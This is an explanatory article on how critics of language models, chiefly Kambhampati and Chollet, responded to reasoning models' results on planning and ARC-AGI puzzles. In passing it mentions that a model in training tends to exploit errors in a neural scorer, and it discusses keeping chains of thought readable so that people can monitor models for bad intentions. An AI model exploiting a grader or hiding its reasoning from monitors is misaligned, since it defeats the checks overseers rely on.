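# How Critics of Language Models Responded to Reasoning Models

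## What the critics had claimed, and the results that tested them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 introduced such models to a mass public, and their fluency intensified an argument among researchers over whether they reasoned or only seemed to. Several well-known scientists held that they only seemed to, and some had experiments to support this view. From September 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and these passed a number of tests that earlier models had failed. The critics responded in quite different ways. How much each result should have changed their minds depends on exactly what they had claimed beforehand.

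### Plain models and reasoning models

Training a plain model starts with terabytes of text from the web, book collections and other sources, as Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. The training software hides a piece of the text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible replacement. The software then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the true piece slightly more probable next time. The result is a very large statistical model of how words and phrases go together. To answer a question, the model picks a probable next token (a word or part of one), adds it to the text and repeats. It spends about the same computation on each token whether the question is easy or hard, so a plain model that replies immediately to a hard question has done very little computation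 on it.

By 2022 researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question led a model to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and get more answers right. Developers train reasoning models to produce long and useful chains of thought. They do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training procedure makes the successful ones more probable.

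OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. A much fuller account came four months later from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team took a plain model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a simple program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A mathematical answer earned a reward if the final result matched the known one, and a piece of code earned it by passing a set of test cases; there was a further reward for keeping to the required layout. The procedure then compared each answer with the other 15:

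$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, "std" is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage over its group. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes token sequences with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A cap on the size of each change, and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, keep the training stable.

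The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, and training did not grade the intermediate steps. The chains of thought still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. At one point, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it stopped to go back over its working. Accuracy and length both jumped when the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

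Extra computation while a model is answering, called test-time compute, also improves results after training has finished. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports AIME scores for o1 and GPT-4o, its predecessor without reasoning training. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a second learned system picked the best of 1,000 attempts. The same o1 network produced all three results, using more computation each time.

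The method needs a way to check whether an answer is right. DeepSeek's team chose not to use a second neural network to score answers on reasoning tasks, because the model in training tends to find and exploit the scorer's errors. In OpenAI's early results, human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks with ordinary language. The gains came first in subjects where answers can be checked, as they could be in most of the critics' own tests.

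### Four claims

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and known for the neural-network software Keras, held that language models only retrieve patterns they have memorised. In June 2024 Chollet called them a "big interpolative memory" in Patel's interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024). On this account, training stores many small solution procedures in the model, and a prompt retrieves the one that fits. Patel objected that models scored about 95% on a standard set of school mathematics problems, which must have required some reasoning. Chollet granted that models could reason in the sense of finding the right template in memory and putting in the new numbers. But Chollet said they could not combine pieces of old procedures into a new one on the spot when no stored template fitted the problem, and that more training data would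 only add to what they had stored. Chollet's earlier paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had laid the ground for this view by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. By that definition, a high score shows skill but not necessarily intelligence, because skill can come from a great deal of practice.

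The second claim was that language models cannot plan. Planning in the technical sense means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as the moves that put a set of blocks into the right stacks. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, made the case in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, based partly on an experiment. Kambhampati's group replaced the names of the actions and objects in planning problems with obscure ones, leaving the logic unchanged. GPT-4's results collapsed, while conventional planning programs had no trouble. Kambhampati called what the models do "universal approximate retrieval". The column also rejected the idea that a model could improve its plans by criticising them, since there was no reason to think that it checked answers any better than it produced them. That objection applies directly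 to reasoning models, because OpenAI said that o1 had learned, through reinforcement learning, to correct its own mistakes.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made the third claim, that models cannot abstract from a few examples. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) defines abstract reasoning as the ability to work out a rule from limited data and apply it to new situations. The study used 480 puzzles, each with a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule and a new grid to transform by the same rule. The puzzles came in 16 groups, each based on a basic concept such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", so a solver who had grasped a concept should do well across its group. People solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33%. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could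 not robustly form abstractions, but said that other ways of prompting it might raise its score.

These three claims are connected, because a model that only retrieves would probably fail at planning and abstraction. A model might fail at planning for some other reason, though, so the failures never proved that it was only retrieving. Success on problems that are new to a model is harder to reconcile with the claim that it only retrieves.

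The fourth claim was that a system trained only on language would never come near human intelligence. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in a 2022 essay that this would hold "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Mitchell and Krakauer quote the essay as an example of one side of the debate, which argues that text teaches the form of language without the experience that gives it meaning. They give the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use correctly although it has never felt a tickle. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

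### Three results

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. On 20 December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o1's successor, o3, had scored 75.7% on Chollet's own puzzle benchmark, where GPT-4o had reached 5%. On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) announced that a Google DeepMind model had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. OpenAI had published an equal score the Saturday before, according to Simon Willison's weblog (2025).

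Since then AI has gone well beyond school contests. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof came out of work with Anthropic's model Claude. Within a day, Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had confirmed it by computer. In planning, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026), found that the best language model solved more problems than the winners of the latest international competition for planning programs.

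### Five kinds of response

A critic can respond to an unwelcome result in five ways. For example, an engineer who has said for years that robots cannot climb stairs might see one do it.

- The engineer withdraws the claim: "I was wrong, robots can climb stairs."
- The engineer narrows it: "They still can't climb a spiral staircase."
- The engineer reclassifies the system: "I was talking about robots on wheels, and this one has legs."
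- The engineer disputes the evidence: "Somebody off stage had a remote control."
- The engineer holds a claim that no score could test: "It gets to the top, but it has no idea what a staircase is."

Any of the five responses can be honest. There may really be a remote control. Reclassifying is fair if the engineer had always written about wheels, but it looks much worse if the engineer first mentions them the day after the demonstration. The same is true of narrowing, so the dates and the original wording matter a good deal. The last response is different because the engineer doesn't need to change anything. If the claim was always about what the robot grasps, the climb didn't test it.

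### How much a result should count

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of a result. It is the probability of the result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, turn it into odds, multiply by the ratio, and turn the odds back into a probability:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

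Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that language models can plan, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A model then solves a batch of newly written planning problems. If this had a 50% chance of happening if models can plan and a 5% chance if they cannot, it was 10 times as likely if they can. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 2.5, so the reader should now give the claim a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%.

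Suppose instead that the problems and their solutions had been on the web for years. Researchers call it contamination when the test questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. A good score might then have a 60% chance if models can plan and a 50% chance if they only remember. The ratio of these chances is 1.2, which raises the odds that models can plan from 0.25 to 0.3, and the probability from 20% to 23%. By the same calculation, a critic who began 80% sure that models cannot plan should be 29% sure after the first result, but still 77% sure after the second.

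The evidence in the first case is strong mainly because the 5% is so low. Raising the 50% to 95% would increase the ratio from 10 to 19, but cutting the 5% to 1% would increase it to 50. A result is decisive against a claim only if the claim made that result improbable. When something happens that a critic flatly said would not, it counts more heavily against the critic than if the prediction had been hedged, but the flat prediction was also more useful.

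The fourth claim is hard to test for this reason. Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that, for models of this size, any test might contain statistical regularities that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. They could point to BERT, an earlier language model that came close to human performance on a test of arguments. A research group then noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When the group altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT did no better than chance. Anyone who expects high scores with or without understanding will assign every exam result a ratio near 1, without contradicting themselves.

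Chollet had taken a position that was easier to refute. When Patel asked in the June 2024 interview what would change his mind, Chollet said it would take a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is new relative to its training data. He also said in advance that a good puzzle score wouldn't count if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. That left some room to argue about any particular score, but not much, since a model's makers know what it trained on. Kambhampati's renaming test came closest to settling in advance how strongly a result would favor one explanation over the other. New names should ruin the plans of a model that is only retrieving, but have little effect on a model that is planning.

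## Subbarao Kambhampati: planning tests and o1

Kambhampati worked on planning long before deep learning, in a field whose best programs come with a proof that any plan they return is correct. He judged language models by that standard. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he called them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an old method that guesses the next word from counts of which words tend to follow which in a large body of text. In his view, a language model does a far more powerful version of this, returning a good plan when its training text contained something similar and otherwise something that only looks like a plan. He wanted to know whether models can do "principled reasoning" or only fake it from memory and pattern finding.

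For the same reason, Kambhampati objects to letting a model criticise its own plans. A system that only retrieves would retrieve its verdicts too. Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one, but only for a system that works through the steps. His group studied the question in a paper on the limits of self-verification, which ML Anthology lists under 2025, and has since called it problematic to use a language model as its own checker.

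Kambhampati proposed an arrangement called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and a separate program, the verifier, checks it. If the verifier finds an error, it sends the plan back, sometimes with an explanation, and the model tries again. The user sees only a plan that has passed. The verifier must be sound, meaning it never passes an invalid plan. The abstract of a University of Notre Dame talk, *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, describes the model as supplying "unfettered idea generation" while other AI systems do the careful vetting.

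A verifier can only choose among the plans that the model suggests. If a model gets 35% of problems right on the first attempt and each new attempt is independent, the chance of at least one correct plan in ten attempts is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%. If the model succeeds once in 600 attempts, the chance in ten attempts is less than 2%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that a model working in a loop with a verifier reached 82% accuracy on a set of block-stacking problems and 70% on a set of package-delivery problems.

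### PlanBench and the renaming test

The group built its benchmark, PlanBench, in 2022, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. It tested every new model on 600 of the benchmark's problems, all from Blocksworld, a standard toy domain in planning research. Each problem has three to five blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand may lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and may put it on the table or on another block with nothing on top. The solver must turn the starting arrangement into the goal arrangement, which takes 2 to 16 steps.

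In one problem, block B sits on block C, blocks A, C and D stand on the table, and the goal is to have C on B. For Mystery Blocksworld, the group kept the rules of this problem but replaced the words. "Object b craves object c" means that B is on C. "Province" means that nothing is on top of an object, "planet" that it is on the table, "pain" that the hand is holding it, and "harmony" that the hand is empty. The model gets the rules in these terms, without the translation.

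| Step | Ordinary wording | Mystery wording | Facts the step needs, in Mystery terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack B from C | Feast b from c | b craves c, province b, harmony |
| 2 | Put down B | Succumb b | pain b |
| 3 | Pick up C | Attack c | province c, planet c, harmony |
| 4 | Stack C on B | Overcome c from b | province b, pain c |

The rules forbid lifting C first. In the ordinary wording, B is in the way, and in the Mystery wording, "province c" is not true until after step 1. Anyone who keeps track of which facts hold after each step will find the plan in either version. A planning program does this without using the meanings of the names. A system that recalls text about stacking blocks has almost no relevant text to recall in the Mystery version.

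Plain models behaved as if they were recalling answers. Of those Valmeekam and colleagues tested, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld, solving 376 of the 600 problems, or 62.6%, but it solved only five on the Mystery version. GPT-4 solved 210 ordinary problems and one Mystery problem. No plain model reached 5% on Mystery problems, even with a worked example in the prompt.

To test whether the models could plan but were confused by the strange vocabulary, the group put a full translation key in the prompt and suggested thinking in terms of blocks. Language models are generally very good at translating between notations, so a model that could combine translating with planning should have come close to its ordinary score, but GPT-4 scored 10%, compared with around 35% ordinarily. This is some of the group's best evidence for the retrieval account because it removes the most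 obvious alternative explanation.

### The test of o1

Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1-preview, the early version of o1, on PlanBench within about a week of its release. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems, or 97.8%. On the Mystery version it solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. The Mystery wording was already public, so the model might have seen it in training. The group then made a new version in which every name was a random string (the action of picking up a block became "u64y1a9apusmslxb"). o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, and earlier models solved none.

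The group then made the task harder in two ways:

- **Longer plans.** On 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which need at least 20 steps, accuracy fell to 23.6%. Most of the successes came on problems that need fewer than 28 steps. Apple researchers would report a similar collapse on larger puzzles in 2025.
- **Impossible goals.** The group altered 100 problems so that no plan could work, for example by asking for C on D and D on C at once. The model recognised 27% of them as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54%. In the remaining 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, which the group marked as wrong. With random names it recognised 16%, and it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

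o1-preview gave some odd justifications, in one case counting A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C.

o1 cost an average of 42 cents per problem, compared with less than 2 cents for GPT-4, and took an average of 40 seconds on the ordinary problems. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in every wording, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer, and its answers are guaranteed to be correct. The group thought this comparison mattered as much as the scores, because people with well-defined planning problems already have a cheaper and more reliable way to solve them. This is a sound argument about which tool to use, but it doesn't show that language models can't plan, since a planner can be slow and expensive.

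The low score on long plans is also weaker evidence than it looks. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that o1-preview's reasoning tokens stopped increasing beyond a certain problem size, as though OpenAI had set a limit, and said this might be lowering its score.

### A new name for a model that passed

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1's result "a quantum improvement" on the benchmark. They had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, and they now wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner". But their paper's title still said that LLMs cannot plan. They reconciled these claims by reclassifying o1 as a large reasoning model (LRM), a new category, and keeping the old claim for plain language models.

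There was a case for treating o1 as different from plain models. OpenAI itself presented o1 as a new series and restarted its numbering. Unlike a plain model, o1 also spent more tokens on harder problems, up to a point. Plain models still scored close to zero on Mystery problems, so o1 did not refute the claim as the group now stated it.

However, the case rested partly on a guess about how o1 worked. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that it used reinforcement learning like Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, but with pieces of reasoning in place of moves, and that it perhaps searched through them while answering. They concluded that it was "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. DeepSeek's R1 then showed that an ordinary language model with further training could gain much the same abilities without such an unusual design. The difference between an LLM and an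 LRM is in their training, so o1 refuted the claim that language models as such cannot plan, but not the claim that predicting text, without that further training, does not produce a planner.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues offer an account of why the training mattered. They describe it as LLM-Modulo moved to an earlier stage, with the outside program checking the model's guesses during training. This keeps the idea that good plans depend on a checker other than the language model. But it drops the proposal's most noticeable requirement, that the checker be present when the model answers, which o1-preview did not need to produce its 587 correct plans.

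In a January 2025 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Do o1 models search?* (2025), Kambhampati discussed "fractal intelligence", meaning that a model does brilliantly on some tasks and fails unpredictably on others. The term fits the scores of 97.8% and 23.6% fairly well.

### Language models against a planner in 2025

In November 2025, three planning researchers outside the group published a harder and cleaner test. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA, a strong conventional planner. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The problems were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

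Each model received the problem in PDDL, a formal language that planning researchers use to describe objects, actions, and each action's conditions and effects. The prompt also included general instructions, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. The model had one attempt and no tools. A validation program checked every step, and a plan with any illegal action counted as a failure. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

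GPT-5 solved 205 problems, LAMA 204, R1 157 and Gemini 155. GPT-5's total depends heavily on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 of 90 problems and LAMA solved 33. On the other six domains together, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. GPT-5 therefore matched LAMA, a specialised planner, only in the total, and the two were good at different domains.

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps. If a model made uncorrected mistakes at random, it would need to get each step right about 99.86% of the time to have an even chance of finishing a 500-step plan. In September 2024, o1-preview had mostly failed on plans longer than 28 steps.

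Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the experiment with every name replaced by a random string. The table shows their results alongside those of the earlier PlanBench tests. Its last column gives the number of problems a model solved after renaming as a share of the number it solved before.

| Model | Test | Ordinary names | After renaming | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld problems | 210 | 1 (Mystery) | under 1% |
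| LLaMA 3.1 405B | same | 376 | 5 (Mystery) | 1% |
| o1-preview | same | 587 | 317 (Mystery) | 54% |
| o1-preview | same | 587 | 224 (random strings) | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 360 large problems in eight domains | 157 | 93 (random strings) | 59% |
| GPT-5 | same | 205 | 152 (random strings) | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | same | 155 | 146 (random strings) | 94% |

LAMA solved 204 both times, since it doesn't use the meaning of names. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the models still depend on that meaning, since all three did worse without it. They are right, but a partial drop in performance doesn't show that a model is only retrieving. Names carry information about a problem, and a person would probably also plan better with "truck" and "package" than with random strings. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, as one would expect if it had to work out from the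 rules what it had previously inferred from the names. On the renamed Blocksworld problems, Gemini solved 28 of 45, the same number as LAMA and more than the 21 it had solved with ordinary names.

The retrieval account had predicted that new names would ruin the plans, but Gemini kept 94% of its score on harder problems. One possible defence of the account is that the companies trained their models on many machine-generated planning problems, including some with scrambled names, since generators for many of the domains are public. The renaming test would then be weaker evidence, because a model could have learned the scrambled names too. But such training would not mean that the model had memorised a 500-step plan for a new problem.

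The planner still cost far less to run. LAMA ran on one processor core, while R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of graphics memory. A user would also need a validator to know which 205 of GPT-5's 360 answers were right. The planner's advantage in accuracy has been shrinking faster. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on its own across four PlanBench test sets, two of them with disguised names. That was within 0.1 points of its score with a system built around PDDL. With the same system, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of the four sets, but it did much worse without it, so the results for unaided models are still uneven.

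Other planning researchers have proposed an approach that Kambhampati would probably like. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) recommend having a language model write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can verify the solver once and then run it with little or no further use of the model.

### Do chains of thought show reasoning?

As the scores rose, the group turned to the text that reasoning models write before answering. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing this text improves the answers, but deny that a reader can treat it as a record of how the model reached them. DeepSeek's team had drawn attention to a moment when its model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person who says "aha" has undergone some inner change, whereas after the model writes the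 word, the network runs again on the same text with one more token.

Pages of loose English are hard to check for validity, so the group ran an experiment with reasoning that a computer could check. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), it trained small models, with half a billion parameters, to find the shortest path through a maze. Each training example contained the maze, the correct path and the working of A\*, a classic search algorithm that keeps one list of squares to explore and another of squares already dealt with. Because the models learned to write their working in the format of A\*, a program could test whether it was valid and whether it led to the path they gave. Valid working was only loosely connected to correct answers, and models often reached the right path after invalid working, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

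The group then trained new models on deliberately wrong working, pairing each maze with the A\* record of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. These models did as well as those trained on correct working, and in some cases better. Accuracy was high when the records were all correct or all swapped, and lower when the training data mixed the two. The group thinks this is because the models benefit from a consistent pattern, whatever the pattern means. Further training with reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's made the paths more accurate but did not reliably make the working more valid.

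In related experiments, including those in *Performative Thinking?* (2025), the length of a model's written reasoning seemed to track a maze's difficulty only when the maze resembled those in its training data. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on an empty grid, where the path is obvious, and often kept writing until it reached its output limit.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the intermediate text as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If $T$ is the task and $PA$ the added text, the addition is useful whenever

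$$P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T \text{ alone})$$

Nothing in this condition requires $PA$ to make sense to a person. They present the idea as speculative.

Most opposing views come from people who have found structure in chains of thought. Some have linked particular kinds of passage, such as backtracking, to correct answers, and others have compared the number of tokens a model uses with the effort people spend on the same problems. Kambhampati and colleagues object that much of this work is qualitative, and that a model trained on human writing would imitate how people talk while solving problems anyway. Several safety researchers have publicly asked AI companies to keep chains of thought readable so that people can monitor models for bad intentions. Kambhampati's group takes the request as a sign that the readability was never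 secure. It would let models drop ordinary language if that improved their answers, and notes that DeepSeek's model became less accurate when the company retrained it to write clean English instead of a mixture of English and Chinese.

The maze experiments show that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. How far this extends to large models is much less certain. A small model may be able to find a path through a maze with hardly any working, in which case the swapped record does no harm. A model might well need its working for a long proof or a 500-step plan. The group has some evidence from outside mazes. When it trained existing Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, those that learned from incorrect working with correct answers outperformed those that learned from correct working. However, Gemini's longer working on renamed planning problems suggests that length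 increases with difficulty in at least some cases that matter.

The argument is strongest on how the text affects the people who read it. In one of the group's studies, people decided whether to accept answers they couldn't check. Seeing the model's working, or a summary of it, made them trust an answer more whether or not it was right, so they were more likely to accept wrong ones. Another study found that R1's long, meandering working was the most useful for training a smaller model but got the lowest ratings from human readers. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from verifying the solution itself, as the verifier does in LLM-Modulo.

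None of this defends the original claim that "language models cannot plan." The scores that counted against that claim don't affect the argument about chains of thought, because a model could produce a correct plan by real planning and still describe the process badly. That argument is still testable, since the group's own experiments could have contradicted it.

The position paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, where Kambhampati also gave an invited workshop talk on 10 July, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* (2026). Later that month, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reported that he calls the intermediate text "mumblings". A long podcast interview, summarised in Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, covered where reasoning models generalise, where they break, and whether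 the new training produces reasoning or "case-based retrieval", in which a system solves a problem by adapting the stored solution to a similar one. The retrieval explanation is the old retrieval hypothesis applied to the new models. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the companies don't publish the problems they use to train the models.

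## François Chollet: the ARC-AGI puzzles and o3

Kambhampati could disguise a planning problem, but he could not be sure what was in a model's training data. Chollet tried to avoid that difficulty by writing puzzles that no solver could have seen before. He published them in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can learn whatever people can learn. Chollet hypothesized that existing methods would not easily beat the puzzles, according to the project history kept by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation he later co-founded.

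Chollet expected language models in particular to fail because he thought they only retrieve stored procedures. In an October 2023 remark that Willison collected, he said that these procedures blend into one another, so a slightly different prompt retrieves a slightly different procedure. He eventually shortened this account to "memorize, fetch, apply". He uses the term fluid intelligence for the ability to handle a task without a stored procedure, and he did not expect bigger models to acquire it.

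For four years the scores supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 got 0% on the puzzles in 2020, GPT-4 stayed close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, although OpenAI had enormously increased the size and training of its models in between. Simple programs that tried combinations of grid operations by brute force had scored as high as 50% years earlier. In 2024 Chollet concluded that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) later reprinted. He complained that the whole industry had committed itself to language models.

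### One puzzle, step by step

ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have the same form as those Mitchell's group gave to GPT-4. Each puzzle usually has three example pairs of grids, and the solver must get every cell of the answer right. The rules rely on ideas small children already have, such as objects, lines, counting and symmetry, so general knowledge gives no advantage.

Willison picked one puzzle that o3 had failed and that he could solve at a glance. Its grids contain coloured rectangles and single blue squares. Here is a smaller puzzle with the same rule, written as numbers, which is how a language model usually receives it. Black is 0, blue is 1 and red is 2.

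```
   Input                Output
0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 2 2 2 0 0 0     0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 2 2 2 0 0 0     0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 2 2 0     0 0 0 1 0 2 2 0
0 0 0 0 0 2 2 0     0 0 0 1 0 2 2 0
0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
```

1. Compare the two grids. A blue line now joins the two blue squares, the larger rectangle has turned blue, and the smaller one is still red.
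2. List rules that would produce this. Perhaps every blue square at the top sends a line downwards. Perhaps blue squares that face each other get joined, and the line turns any rectangle it crosses blue. Perhaps the line has nothing to do with it and the biggest rectangle always turns blue.
3. Check them against the next pair. Suppose its blue squares sit at the left and right ends of a row, and the line between them crosses the smaller of two rectangles, which turns blue. Only the rule about joining and crossing survives.
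4. Apply that rule to the new grid, where there may be two pairs of blue squares and six rectangles.

A language model's training data certainly includes lines, rectangles and recolouring. It is much less likely to include this particular combination, and Chollet had said that language models would fail on this kind of novelty.

### The December 2024 test

Before announcing o3, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test it. ARC Prize used 400 public puzzles and a "semi-private" set of 100. It does not publish the semi-private puzzles, but testing a company's model sends them to that company's servers. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 in two settings, with either 6 or 1,024 attempts (samples) per puzzle.

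| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are the number of tokens multiplied by a list price, and they have changed a lot because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. The table uses $80 per million tokens, the rate ARC Prize adopted in December 2025. ARC Prize still lists $167 per puzzle for the smaller public run, which appears to be left over from an earlier, much higher rate. On the day of the announcement, Willison multiplied the cost then given for that run by 172, the ratio of computation between the two settings, and got about $1.1 million for the larger one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5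 a puzzle. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 cut o3's failure rate on the semi-private set from 24.3% to 12.5% and cost around 170 times as much.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, which would be 300 of its 400 puzzles. ARC Prize disclosed this next to the scores and added that it had not yet tested a version without that training. OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and that a public training set is meant for preparing solvers.

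Chollet had said in the June 2024 interview that he would discount a good score from a model trained on millions of similar puzzles. o3 had trained on only three hundred. It could have learned the format and some common types of rule from them, but not the answers to the semi-private puzzles, whose rules differ from puzzle to puzzle. Some of the gain probably came from this practice.

The benchmark itself is also open to doubt, because by the end of 2024 a large ensemble of low-compute programs from the ARC Prize competition could score 81% on the hidden puzzles. A high score therefore did not require anything like general intelligence. But programmers had built those systems for ARC, while o3 was a general model that also answered questions about chemistry and law. Chollet's claim was about general models. If it had been true of o3, a score near 75.7% would have been very improbable, which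 makes this one of the clearest tests that any of the critics faced.

### What Chollet withdrew and what he kept

In his report for ARC Prize the same day, Chollet conceded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and that this was a qualitative change from earlier models. He wrote that earlier models could not recombine stored procedures into a new one, and added, "The o series of models fixes that."

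This is a withdrawal, and a prompt one. He could have disputed the evidence by pointing to the 300 training puzzles, and he didn't.

Chollet kept two claims. One was that scaling had failed. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote, and he argued that training a bigger model of the same kind on more data, as companies had done from 2019 to 2023, would not have been enough. The GPT scores support him. His comment that "architecture is everything" has held up less well, since DeepSeek's R1 showed a month later that an ordinary language model could learn to reason through further training.

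That matters for Chollet's remark that OpenAI set the field back. The industry's obsession with language models would have wasted years if the route to fluid intelligence had led away from them, but the first system that Chollet credited with adapting to new tasks was one OpenAI built on a language model, about six months after the Patel interview. In his account of o3, the language model is essential because it stores the procedures and guides the choice of which ones to try. When Afifi-Sabet reprinted the old remark in October 2026, an OpenAI model had just achieved the highest scores yet on Chollet's newest benchmark.

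He also said that o3 was not AGI. It failed some very easy puzzles, and it left about 9% of the public set unsolved even with 1,024 samples, including the puzzle with the blue lines. Early trials suggested that o3 might score below 30% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. Chollet added that passing ARC-AGI-1 had never been meant as proof of AGI, and that ARC Prize had been repeating this all year.

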